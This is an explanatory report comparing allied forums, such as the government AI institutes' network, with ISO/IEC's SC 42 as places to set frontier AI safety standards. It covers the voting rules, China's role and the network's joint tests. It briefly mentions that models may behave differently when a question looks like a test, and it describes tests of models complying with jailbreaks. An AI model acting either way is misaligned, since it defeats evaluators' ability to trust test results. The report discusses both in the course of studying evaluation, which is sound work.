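# Setting frontier AI safety standards in allied groups or in universal bodies

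## What a frontier AI safety standard is and who can write one

A frontier AI safety standard is a documented, repeatable way of testing the most capable general-purpose AI models or managing the severe harm they could do. Like other standards, it is voluntary unless a law or a contract requires it. Bodies that choose their own members do most of the work on such standards: a network of government AI institutes that does not include China, the agencies of individual states, and an industry forum. ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission), the worldwide bodies in which China votes, have written mainly about AI in general.

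A government laboratory or an AI company might develop a test that shows whether a model could help an amateur produce a dangerous virus. The test does little good if only its inventor runs it, or if every developer runs it differently, so somebody has to turn it into a common rule. The inventor could agree on the rule with a few friendly governments, leave it to the companies that build such models, or submit it to a body where every country has a seat. Whoever chooses also has to decide whether to include China, whose companies build advanced models too.

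On 21 September 2026, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, asked the United States to lead an effort on global standards for frontier models. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, the company would build on the existing AI safety institutes, government-backed bodies that test advanced models, and would run the work through the American one, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The plan did not state a role for China. Yet US and Chinese officials had discussed a dialogue the previous weekend in which each country would notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to be a national security risk, as Curi (2026) reported in *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track*. According to Lim (2026), in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, China wants not only notification but an equal seat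 where countries set AI standards.

### Models, tests, thresholds and frameworks

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) defines frontier AI as highly capable AI that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. The definition depends on what a model might be able to do, so the set of frontier models changes as AI improves. Anthropic's Claude Mythos is one example. In Z/Yen's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* (2026), Gealy discussed how such models could amplify cyber threats.

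An evaluation is a set of tasks that a tester gives to a model, usually to measure what it can do. A simple one might consist of multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science. The evaluations discussed here test whether a model would be useful for cyberattacks or for making chemical and biological weapons. The government institutes' guide, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), lists many ways to get a misleading result. A prompt that works well for one model can make another look less capable than it is. A model with internet access may look up the answers, and some models behave differently when a question looks like part of a test. Two careful laboratories can therefore test the same model and get different results, which is the practical reason for a common method.

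A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a developer must add particular safeguards. Anthropic's thresholds, which it calls AI Safety Levels, are loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. Such thresholds are much vaguer than those in older industries. Ziosi and colleagues point out that aviation standards require fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, while AI developers mostly describe in words a disaster they want to avoid.

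A safety framework is a developer's written policy that connects these pieces. It sets out which risks the developer watches for, where the thresholds lie, how it will test for them and what it will do when a model crosses one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the core of these policies "if-then commitments". Under Meta's framework, for instance, the level of risk determines whether the company releases a model, holds it back or stops developing it. Sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum, the non-profit body of large AI developers, has since counted 12 developers that have one.

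On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed a starting point for standards that all developers would share. One of its principles is that a developer should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going beyond each successive threshold. Stephen Downes (2026), in a commentary under the same title, dismissed the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is harsh, but a threshold can serve as a common standard only after someone has set its level and decided which safeguards are sufficient, and the proposal does neither. The choice between allied groups and universal bodies determines who makes those decisions.

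### Five kinds of standard

Standards serve different purposes. *Different types of standards*, a guide from the British AI Standards Hub, covers five kinds, shown here with an AI example of each.

| Kind | What it fixes | AI case |
|---|---|---|
| Terminology | Shared words and definitions | What counts as an "evaluation" |
| Process and management | How an organisation goes about a task | ISO/IEC 23894, on managing risk from AI |
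| Measurement | Metrics and points of reference | A scale for how much AI research runs without people |
| Product testing and performance | Test methods and required results | ISO/IEC 42119-8, a draft on testing generative AI |
| Interface | Compatibility between products | AI services from different makers that work together |

Process, measurement and testing standards matter most for severe risks. A test can reveal that a model has a dangerous ability, but a process standard is needed to require someone to act on the result. Interface standards do little directly to prevent a catastrophe. The policy brief *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) singles out the same three kinds for the institutes' joint work, though it groups measurement and testing together because they overlap so much.

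Inconsistent terminology causes real trouble. NAAIMES uses "evaluation" for a set of tasks, while acknowledging that others use it for the whole activity of testing. In ISO's risk vocabulary, "risk evaluation" is the step at which an organisation compares the risk it has analysed with the risk it is willing to accept. Two governments could therefore sign a promise to evaluate models before release and mean different things by it.

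Some topics are not ready for a standard. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* summarises a 2024 plan in which the US standards agency NIST listed shared testing practices and incident response plans as urgent and ready. NIST judged that interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs, needed more basic science. Existing process standards also fit frontier models loosely. Ziosi and colleagues found that ISO's risk standards offer a mature structure but remain abstract and were not written with frontier AI in mind. The companies' frameworks are more specific, with prescribed tests and triggers, but they seldom explain how a test score translates into the likelihood or severity of harm. A good frontier standard would have to explain this, and nobody has yet worked out how to do it convincingly.

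### Formal standards, de facto standards and shared methods

People use the word "standard" for things with very different status. A formal standard is a document that experts and stakeholders develop by consensus and a recognised body approves, as AI Standards Hub's *Introducing AI standards* explains. Formal standards approved by ISO or IEC are international, but a country can also write its own. In June 2026 INCITS, an accredited American committee, invited participants to a project on managing the unique risks of frontier AI, according to ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). A finished text from that project would be a formal American standard.

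A de facto standard exists without formal approval because most of the relevant actors do the same thing. Safety frameworks are partway to becoming one. Most leading developers have a framework, and the documents share a general outline, but the specifics vary. Amazon sets a single threshold for each area of risk while OpenAI sets two, and companies define the same danger differently.

A shared method is an agreement among evaluators about how to do a piece of work. It doesn't need approval from a recognised body or wide use by industry. The clearest example is a July 2026 guide from the government institutes' network, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES, or the Network). The guide explains to third-party evaluators, who are independent of the developer, how to define what they want to measure, choose existing tests, draw out a model's full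 ability, and check the records for errors. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australia's Department of Industry, 2025) describes an earlier exercise in which Network members jointly tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages.

The July guide is not an international safety standard. Before the International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) wrote in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* that the Network was not a standard-setting body, though it could build the consensus that formal standards need. The guide also covers only tests that a computer can score. It leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of AI agents that act on their own, and studies of how much a model helps a person carry out a task. These are among the tests most directly relevant to catastrophic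 misuse.

The same technical instructions can move from one status to another, which changes who has approved them and who has reason to follow them. The Network built its guide on a draft by NIST. Singapore developed its draft for ISO and IEC on testing generative AI from toolkits it first wrote for domestic use, according to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark*. The head of the Frontier Model Forum publicly backs the INCITS project.

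### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

Law is the most direct way to give a standard force. A legislature can state a general duty, and a regulator can then point to a standard as a way of meeting it. Governments like this arrangement because it spares them from writing technical detail themselves, an advantage that the International Chamber of Commerce stresses in *AI governance and standards* (2025). European standards bodies are writing standards to support the EU's AI Act in this way. Developers can use the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the Act. The code requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible, but evaluators still need a method for making them so, which a standard can supply.

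Buyers can promote a standard through procurement and contracts without any new law. A ministry can refuse to buy a model unless the supplier has tested it in a specified way, and a bank can write the same condition into its agreement with an AI company. The supplier can still ignore the standard, but it will lose the customer. If enough large buyers ask for the same thing, it becomes normal practice even for companies that no regulator can reach.

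Under OpenAI's September proposal, each government would decide whether to put the standards into law. The company wrote that the standards themselves "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements". Agreeing on a standard abroad and making it compulsory at home are separate decisions, and a body that is good at drafting standards may have no influence over their enforcement.

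### Universal bodies and exclusive venues

A universal body is a standards organisation open to every country's national standards body. The main examples are ISO and IEC, whose joint subcommittee SC 42 writes international AI standards. National delegations have equal votes, and experts take part through their country's single member organisation. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, also writes standards for the whole world, but companies can join it directly.

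An exclusive venue is a forum whose members choose who may join. The Network is the broadest of those relevant here. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists its ten members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Most are American allies or close partners.

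A single state's agency is narrower still. CAISI, part of NIST, drafts testing practice for the United States and takes part in the Network, where NIST (2026) says it will "advocate for U.S. interests". Security agencies can also test models under classification, so that outsiders see neither the method nor the result. China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in February 2025.

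The members of the Frontier Model Forum are large AI developers rather than countries. They publish shared safety practices and exchange some information only among themselves.

A group can also limit who writes a rule and still let anyone read it. Only the Network's members drafted its July guide, but the Network then published the text, so a developer in Beijing can follow it as easily as one in London. Canada's institute has argued for maximum transparency about test methods, except for sensitive material such as data on chemical or biological weapons. Under that approach, an outsider could learn how evaluators test a model without obtaining the most dangerous questions.

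*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* compares possible groupings of countries by their responsiveness, legitimacy and expertise. The wider argument over venues also involves secrecy and reach, which makes six criteria:

- Speed: how soon a venue can agree on a rule, and revise it when the technology changes.
- Technical depth: whether the people drafting the rule have the skill and the access to models that the subject demands.
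- Security: whether participants can handle dangerous or secret information without leaking it.
- Legitimacy: whether those affected by a rule accept the right of its writers to make it.
- Uptake: how many governments and companies actually use the result.
- Coverage: whether the rule reaches every developer able to build a dangerous model.

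## How ISO and IEC write AI standards and what China does there

ISO and IEC set up SC 42, their joint subcommittee on artificial intelligence, in 2017, and it held its first meeting in Beijing in April 2018. Its parent committee, JTC 1, covers all of information technology. According to the committee's *JTC 1 Business Plan 2025* (2026), 47 national bodies and more than 4,500 experts take part in its work.

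SC 42's output has grown quickly. In December 2020 ISO counted six published standards and 22 in development, and it now lists 58 standards. Longterm Wiki's undated summary, *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42*, gives 41 published and 48 in development, figures that must date from between those two counts. The committee had 31 participating members, which must vote, and 16 observing members, which may comment, in December 2020.

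Since 5 October 2026, a single edition of the *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1* from ISO/IEC (2026) has set the votes and deadlines for writing these standards. It replaced the separate supplements that ISO, IEC and JTC 1 had to their common procedures, a change announced in ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Newsletter No.10 (Q2 2026)* (2026).

### From proposal to published standard

In October 2024, SC 42 met at Versailles and considered a proposal for a standard framework for describing machine-learning models, with a Chinese expert, Wanzhong Ma, as editor. The United Kingdom and the United States objected and seven other countries abstained, but the committee sent the proposal to a ballot, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024). By July 2025 the proposal had become an approved project, ISO/IEC 25623.

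Under the current rules, a proposal like this one needs approval from two-thirds of the participating members that vote. A member that votes no must give its reasons, or its vote does not count. In a committee as large as SC 42, at least five of the members in favour must also nominate experts to do the work. That could become an obstacle for frontier AI, because few countries have companies that build the most capable models. ISO and IEC can waive the requirement if very few members have the necessary knowledge, but only at the committee's request.

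The experts then write a working draft. Members appoint them, but they take part in a personal capacity rather than for their countries. Once the experts agree, the draft goes to the whole committee for written comments, which are countries' main opportunity to change the content. The committee must respond to every comment and may go through several drafts before the chair judges that members agree. The chair can skip this stage if the experts already agree.

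Every national body can vote at the enquiry ballot, including those that never joined SC 42. If the draft passes and needs no technical changes, it goes straight to publication. If it passes but needs technical changes, the experts usually revise it and ISO and IEC hold a final ballot, at which national bodies can only accept or reject the text.

| Stage | Who takes part | Time | Condition for moving on |
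|---|---|---|---|
| New work item proposal | Participating members | 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair shortens it | Two-thirds of votes in favour, and experts from at least five members |
| Working draft | Appointed experts | No fixed period | Consensus among the experts |
| Committee draft | All committee members | 8 to 16 weeks for each draft | Consensus of participating members, as the chair judges it |
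| Enquiry draft | All national bodies | 12 weeks | Two-thirds of participating members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Final draft | All national bodies | 6 weeks | Same as for the enquiry draft |
| Publication | ISO and IEC offices | 6 weeks | Correction of errors |
| Review | The committee | Within 5 years for a first edition | A decision to confirm, revise, amend or withdraw |

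Abstentions do not count in any of these votes. Nor do votes against an enquiry or final draft that come without technical comments.

The ballots and the comment period take 38 weeks in total if each happens once and runs for its normal length. Drafting takes much longer. ISO and IEC automatically cancel a project that has not reached its final ballot within 36 months, although the committee can get one extension of up to a year.

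Earlier projects show roughly how fast the work moves, though they ran under older rules. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), SC 42 formed an advisory group on a management standard for AI in October 2019 and approved the project a year later. The resulting standard, ISO/IEC 42001, came out in 2023. In April 2023 the committee agreed to hold a ballot on a taxonomy of AI methods and capabilities. At Versailles it moved the taxonomy's planned publication to April 2027, over a British objection, so the taxonomy will have to cover systems that did not exist when the work began.

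When a subject is still developing, a committee can instead publish a technical specification, which skips the enquiry ballot and needs only one eight-week vote at the end, again with a two-thirds majority. There are also faster routes for urgent needs. A committee can start revising a text whenever it thinks necessary, without waiting five years. After the first review, however, it can confirm a standard for up to 12 years at a time, which would be a very long time to keep a method of testing frontier models.

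### Why one country can delay a standard but not veto it

A country has only one vote in SC 42, even if it has separate member organisations in ISO and IEC. If 30 participating members and 10 other national bodies vote on an enquiry draft and nobody abstains, the draft passes with at least 20 votes in favour from participating members and no more than 10 votes against overall. Defeating it would therefore take 11 votes against, from any of the 40 countries.

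Before the ballots, the committee works by consensus, which does not require unanimity. ISO/IEC define it as "general agreement, characterized by the absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues". The opposition has to come from an important part of the interests concerned, and the committee's leaders decide whether it does. They must try in good faith to resolve it but do not have to succeed, because sustained opposition is "not akin to a right to veto".

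A determined government can still take up a lot of time. It can submit a long list of comments, all of which need a response, and keep raising an objection at meetings. If one other participating member joins it, the two can force a meeting to discuss the chair's decision on how to proceed with a draft.

It can also appeal within eight weeks of a decision, for example by arguing that the committee broke the rules or acted against the interests of public safety. An appeal can pass from the parent committee to a technical management board and finally to the ISO Council or IEC Board, which has 12 weeks to decide. Nobody can appeal its decision. Work on the draft continues through the final ballot during an appeal, but publication has to wait.

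This protects other countries from a Chinese veto, and it also prevents the United States from keeping Chinese proposals out. For example, two of the world's leading AI powers opposed even holding a ballot on the machine-learning framework but could not stop the project.

If any country has a procedural advantage in SC 42, it is the United States. An American, Wael Diab, chairs the committee until the end of 2027, and the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) runs its secretariat. The secretariat nominates the next chair, whom JTC 1 must approve by a two-thirds majority. The position is valuable because the chair judges whether there is consensus, although the chair has no vote and the rules require the chair to set national loyalties aside.

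### What the standards require, and where they stop

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies and routines that govern how an organisation develops or uses AI. The organisation must assign responsibilities, assess and treat risks, consider the effects of its systems on people and society, keep records, audit itself and correct problems. An outside auditor can certify that it does so, but the certificate covers the management system and does not establish that any particular model is safe.

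ISO/IEC 23894 is guidance and contains no requirements. It adapts ISO's general risk management process to AI. In that process, an organisation identifies its risks, analyses them, compares them with what it is willing to accept, chooses a response and monitors the outcome.

If a developer's tests suggested that a new model could help a novice make a dangerous virus, 42001 would require the developer to assess the risk, choose a response and check whether the response worked. The standard leaves the developer to decide which test to run, what result is too dangerous and when to withhold the model. A company with lax criteria could therefore follow the process faithfully and still release a dangerous model. This gap is unsurprising, because most organisations that use the standard will never build a model of this kind.

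SC 42's work on testing comes closer. The committee created the ISO/IEC 42119 series at Versailles, on the recommendation of a working group it shares with JTC 1's software engineering committee. One part gives an overview of testing AI systems, and another covers verification and validation, which check that a system meets its specification and suits its intended use. The committee has since added work on red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Together with Singapore's draft on generative AI, these documents could give laboratories around the world a common way to plan and report tests.

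They would still leave the hardest parts of a frontier evaluation to someone else. To test whether a model could help with a biological weapon, an evaluator needs suitable tasks, a way to draw out the model's full ability and a judgement about how much help is too much. A general test method can specify how to document those choices, but not what they should be. The 42119 series does not set capability thresholds either.

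ISO/IEC TS 25568, guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems, is probably the project closest to frontier AI. China leads the project, which was still at an early stage in December 2025. Its contributors included experts from Alibaba Cloud, a Chinese company whose group builds advanced models. The universal body's work on AI risk therefore already involves a frontier developer that has no place in the allied network.

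### China's delegation and its aims

China prepares its work for SC 42 through a national mirror committee, SAC/TC28/SC42. The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), which sits under the industry ministry, runs the secretariat. SESEC, a European-funded project that follows Chinese standards work, says in its *Report on SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting 2025* (2025) that the committee has 27 working groups, 62 expert members and 602 member companies. The committee also writes domestic standards, so only part of its effort goes into ISO and IEC.

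China plays a substantial part in SC 42. More than 100 Chinese experts have registered with the committee, 23 of whom joined in 2024. SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025) found Chinese convenors in charge of two of the five main working groups, on data and on computational approaches. The data group still had an American convenor in late 2024. The groups closest to safety have had leaders from other countries. At Versailles, SC 42 appointed an Irish convenor for the group on trustworthiness and a British one for the group on testing, both until the end of 2027.

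Chinese experts have led six SC 42 publications and were leading five more projects at the end of 2025. Only two of the six are full international standards, on data quality and on knowledge engineering. Two are technical specifications, on measuring how well a system classifies data and on keeping automated AI systems controllable. The other two are technical reports, which by rule contain no requirements. ISO counts 58 SC 42 publications, so Chinese experts have led roughly a tenth of them.

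In July 2025 the mirror committee said that it would turn Chinese standards into international ones, submit more proposals and seek leading roles in AI governance, trustworthiness and data. It also planned to promote its AI benchmarks abroad, including ways of evaluating artificial general intelligence, or AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks. If China brought such a benchmark to SC 42, the committee would have to consider something much closer to frontier evaluation than its present work. The government's target for 2026 was to take part in at least 20 international AI standards.

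China has good commercial reasons, as well as political ones, to want international standards that work and that resemble its own. In April 2026 CESI brought together more than 30 leaders and experts from research institutes and from companies such as Huawei, Alibaba and Xiaomi. Officials from three government departments also attended. According to SESEC's *SAC/SC42 (Artificial Intelligence) April Updates* (2026), the participants discussed the trouble Chinese companies have meeting foreign rules and concluded that standards had become critical for access to overseas markets.

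### The Chengdu meeting

The United States and China both still take part in JTC 1 despite their rivalry. CESI hosted the committee's plenary in Chengdu from 10 to 14 November 2025. The attendance list in ISO/IEC JTC 1's *10-14 November 2025, Chengdu, China* (2025) has 27 participating members. The United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea attended, as did Russia, Belarus and Iran. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *4 – 8 May 2026, São Paulo, Brazil* (2026) shows that the American and Chinese delegations both attended again the following May.

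China sent 29 of the more than 100 delegates at the Chengdu meeting and got several things it wanted. SESEC's *China Hosted Second Plenary Meeting of ISO/IEC JTC1 in 2025* (2025), which draws on a Chinese account, lists a new group on neuromorphic computing (hardware modelled on the brain) with a Chinese convenor, two Chinese-led technology reports and approval to revise a smart-city standard.

The United States also gained from the meeting China hosted. JTC 1, the committee above SC 42, appointed an American, Laura Lindsay, as its next chair, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Newsletter No.8 (Q4 2025)* (2026). Her term runs from 2027 to 2029, subject to approval by the ISO and IEC management boards.

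None of the main decisions in Chengdu concerned frontier AI. The meeting is good evidence that American and Chinese experts can still work together on routine technical matters. Since nobody asked them to agree on how to test a model for dangerous capabilities, it is much weaker evidence that they could.

### Does China manipulate standards bodies?

Critics in the United States and Europe have long worried that the Chinese government uses standards bodies to advance its industrial and political aims, with companies and experts acting under its direction. DigiChina's *Chinese Interests Take a Big Seat at the AI Governance Table* (2018), a careful early version of this concern, said the government wanted royalties from patents in technical standards, international prestige and a say in rules that others used to write without it. If China succeeded, DigiChina warned, government-driven technical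 organisations might drown out the independent civil society groups that inform the debate in Europe and North America.

In 2023 Matt Sheehan and Jacob Feldgoise of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, argued in *What Washington Gets Wrong About China and Technical Standards* that American policymakers misunderstood how standards bodies work and overestimated the danger of Chinese manipulation.

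The complaint is stronger for the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) than for ISO and IEC. Governments are the ITU's members, so a technical dispute there is also a diplomatic one. In 2019 Huawei and Chinese partners brought the ITU a plan called New IP to redesign the basic rules for moving data across the internet. Western critics argued that the design would give governments more control over their networks, and the ITU did not adopt it. The episode explains why people distrust Chinese proposals in the ITU, but it is little evidence about SC 42, where the ITU can attend and comment but has no vote.

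The records from SC 42's Versailles meeting fit Sheehan and Feldgoise's view better than the critics'. The committee agreed to hold ballots on six proposals for new work, despite objections to some of them. The United States objected to four, one with a Chinese editor and three with Indian editors. The United Kingdom also objected to four: two with Indian editors, one with a Chinese editor and one with a Korean editor. An Indian proposal on the quality of data that generative AI produces drew the most objections. One meeting is a small sample, but the two countries seem sceptical of many new projects, whoever proposes them.

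Members also object when they think a Chinese-led group is overreaching. In Chengdu, the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan questioned the scope of JTC 1's subcommittee on brain-computer interfaces, which has a Chinese chair. The subcommittee now has a group clarifying its scope, and JTC 1 has asked for a progress report.

Chinese ministries set targets, a state institute coordinates the companies, and officials attend the strategy meetings. Coordination alone is not manipulation. Every national body is supposed to arrive with a settled position, and NIST says openly that it will advocate for American interests in the Network. It would be manipulation if, for example, experts voted against their technical judgement on orders from above, or a convenor ignored objections to push a text through. No such case from SC 42 has come to light.

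If China has disproportionate influence, it is more likely to come from drafting than from voting. A country with 100 experts can supply editors, write first drafts and attend every working group, while a small country may struggle to send anyone. Working groups settle much of a standard's content before the ballots. A committee can limit how many experts each member appoints to a group, which offers some protection. Outsiders cannot easily check how well this limit works, because the Directives exclude the media from meetings and forbid participants to comment publicly on what others said there.

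## The network of government AI institutes and its membership

The Network's ten government members compare ways of testing advanced AI. China is not a member, although it took part in the summit that led to the Network's creation. But it can propose projects, supply editors and vote in SC 42.

### From Bletchley Park to San Francisco

The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The summit focused mainly on severe risks from the most advanced models, and Britain invited China despite fierce opposition. A vice minister of science and technology led a delegation of Chinese academics, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025). China signed the resulting Bletchley Declaration alongside the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and 25 other countries. The signatories resolved to support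 "an internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety".

Britain and the United States announced the first two AI safety institutes at the same summit. Japan, Singapore and the European Union followed in early 2024. At first the institutes cooperated in pairs. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an April 2024 agreement between the American and British institutes as an example. A larger group could divide up research that each institute would otherwise have to do alone.

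At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union agreed to form such a group. Their Seoul Statement is the Network's founding document, but it set no specific goals or procedures and only listed what cooperation "may include", such as coordinating research, developing best practices and building evaluations together. Chinese representatives attended this summit too, and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI signed the companies' promise to publish safety frameworks, but China did not sign the Seoul Statement.

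Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, launched the Network in Seoul. Its technical experts first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. China was not a member, but DigiChina notes that individual Chinese experts joined some of the meetings.

The United States was the Network's first chair and committed $11 million to it. Of that, $3.8 million was to come through the US Agency for International Development, which the Trump administration largely dismantled in 2025, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). The new administration also emphasized safety less. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025 that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. In June the United States removed "safety" from its institute's name. The British institute had already replaced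 the word with "security".

At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the Network's members also dropped "safety" from its name and made the United Kingdom their coordinator. In *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, UK government officials attributed the name change to the Network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, but did not explain why these required removing "safety".

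Members now present their work mainly as a way to help governments and businesses trust and adopt AI. They still discuss severe risks, including how to handle tests related to chemical and biological weapons. But the Network has so far concentrated on methods for measuring what AI can do in general, rather than methods for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release.

### Ten members and no published rule for joining

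Kenya is the surprising choice among the Network's ten members. Germany and Italy had signed the Seoul Statement and seemed likely to join, but in September 2024 Raimondo and the secretary of state, Antony Blinken, announced that the final member would be Kenya, which had not signed it.

Most of the Network's members are treaty allies of the United States, but Kenya and Singapore are not, so its membership does not simply follow US military alliances.

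The Network does not appear to have a public rule about who can apply, who decides, or what an institute must be able to do. France, Kenya and Australia joined in 2024 before they had named an institute, so having one was not a condition then. Having one has not guaranteed membership either. India announced its institute in January 2025, and the Network planned to meet at India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026, but India was still not a member in July 2026.

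China had no institute in 2024, and DigiChina considers this at least part of the reason for its absence from the network, while acknowledging that the full story is unclear. France's case weakens that explanation, because the other members let France name its institute later and could have done the same for China if they had wanted it to join. China may also never have asked to join.

The Network has no published criteria for admitting members, which is a practical problem now that China has a counterpart institute. A country that wants to join has to find out informally whether the existing members would welcome it, and if they would not, there is no formal refusal to appeal. SC 42, by contrast, has a joining procedure that any country can look up.

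### What the joint tests taught

Members ran three joint testing exercises in the Network's first year, mainly to try out methods and learn what would stop laboratories in different countries from getting comparable results.

The American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot before the San Francisco meeting. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, ability in several languages and "closed-domain" hallucinations, in which a model invents details that are not in a document it was given. None of these tests measures catastrophic risk. They suited a pilot because the model was openly available and the tasks were not secret, so every institute could run the same tests without negotiating access.

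Singapore led the second exercise, the multilingual one that Australia's industry department has described, in time for the Paris summit of February 2025. The participants tested two open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download and run, in ten languages:

- Cantonese, English, Farsi, French and Japanese
- Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu

They translated more than 6,000 prompts to test whether the models would help with violent or non-violent crime, reveal private information, infringe intellectual property or comply with jailbreaks, prompts designed to bypass their safeguards. People and a language model scored the answers.

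The strength of the safeguards varied by language and type of harm, as did the reliability of the automated scoring compared with human judgement. The second result matters more for standards because if an automated scorer is less accurate in Telugu than in English, a difference between two scores may reflect the scorer rather than the model under test. The participants also found that translators needed to adapt prompts to local culture and human scorers needed clearer instructions.

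In July 2025 the members published a third exercise, on AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps with tools such as a web browser. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cybersecurity. The participants tested a mix of open and closed models on tasks from public benchmarks. Because testing agents was still so new, they focused on problems of method rather than ranking the models.

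The cybersecurity work came closest to the severe risks that frontier standards need to address. But it used public tasks, which a model may have seen in training, and evaluators would not want to test the most dangerous abilities in public. The exercises show that ten governments with different languages and resources can run a test together, but not that they could agree on a dangerous result, since nobody had to make that decision.

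### From eight points of agreement to a first guide

After San Diego, members published eight points on which they agreed. As UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets them out, an evaluator should:

- decide what it wants to find out before it starts
- explain its methods so that others can repeat the work
- match the test conditions to the purpose, whether that is to find a model's best performance or its ordinary performance
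- check the quality of the results, for instance by reading transcripts
- report each evaluation separately
- make the main findings understandable to non-specialists
- take steps to make results valid, such as estimating uncertainty
- consider different languages and cultures

Few evaluators would object to these eight points, but they would be too loose as a standard. Two institutes could follow all of them and still get scores that couldn't be compared. The point about purpose is the most useful for severe risks. A company choosing a customer service model wants to know how it usually performs, while a government worried about a cyberattack needs to know the most a determined attacker could do with the model.

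The Network turned some of these principles into instructions in a best practice guide, which it completed for its Seoul meeting in July 2026, 20 months after it first met. It wrote the guide for third-party evaluators, reasoning that businesses and governments inside and outside the Network would need evaluators' help in deciding how to adopt AI (NAAIMES, 2026). The guide covers only automated tests, in which a language model often does the scoring (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models*, 2026).

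Its advice on comparability and record-keeping is specific enough to form the basis of a standard. UK AISI says this advice covers the settings under which a model produces its answers, the criteria for scoring them, and the logs an evaluator should keep. An auditor could check all of these. If two laboratories used the same settings and criteria, readers could reasonably compare their scores, and if the results still differed, the logs would help explain why. A standards committee would mainly need to turn the recommendations into requirements and specify what a log must contain.

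The advice on defining objectives, choosing benchmarks and drawing out a model's ability depends more on judgement. Under this advice, an evaluator should keep improving its prompts and tools until it has measured the model at a level relevant to its objective. That is sensible, but two careful evaluators could stop at different points and reach different conclusions about the same model. A standard for this part would need to set a minimum effort, such as a number of attempts or hours of expert work, and the right minimum would probably change as models and techniques improved.

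Members had also listed five questions in February on which they did not agree:

| Open question | Why it matters for frontier safety |
|---|---|
| Should an evaluation start from a "risk model", a theory of how the measured ability could lead to harm? | Without one, a high score in chemistry says little about the likelihood of an attack |
| What should evaluators do first when time and money are short? | A small institute cannot test every model for every danger |
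| What should they publish and what should they withhold? | Openness helps others to check a test but can also spread dangerous knowledge |
| How flexible should report templates be? | A fixed template makes reports comparable but may not suit every test |
| How should they test whole AI systems and not just models? | Tools and safeguards change what a model can do in practice |

Individual institutes have since proposed answers to some of these questions. France's institute recommends that evaluators first identify the decision their results will inform, then start with light tests and go deeper only if those raise concerns. Singapore's institute recommends realistic test environments and a combination of rule-based, automated and human scoring for whole systems. The series also includes Canada's contribution, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, and a post from the safety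 unit of the EU's AI Office. Each post gives its own institute's view and does not bind the others.

The question about risk models is the hardest to avoid. A country could adopt the guide's advice on settings and logs without a view on how AI might cause a catastrophe, but it would need one to set a capability threshold, because a threshold implies some account of what happens when a model crosses it. Members plan to work next on further best practices, particularly for agents, which would fill one of the largest gaps in the first guide.

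### China's counterpart

Chinese experts began openly discussing an institute of their own in June 2024, a month after the Seoul summit, when panellists at a Beijing conference expressed enthusiasm for the idea. In July the Communist Party's leadership set the goal of creating a system to supervise AI safety. Several groups then seem to have competed to become the national institute. Institutes opened in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites appeared that claimed to represent a national one. The official national body, CnAISDA, launched at a side event of the Paris summit in February 2025.

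CnAISDA is a coalition of eight existing institutions. They include Tsinghua University, Peking University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and CAICT and CCID, two research bodies linked to the industry ministry. Tsinghua provides the coalition's address and telephone number. This structure let the government avoid choosing one institution over the others. Canada, France and India also built their institutes from existing organisations.

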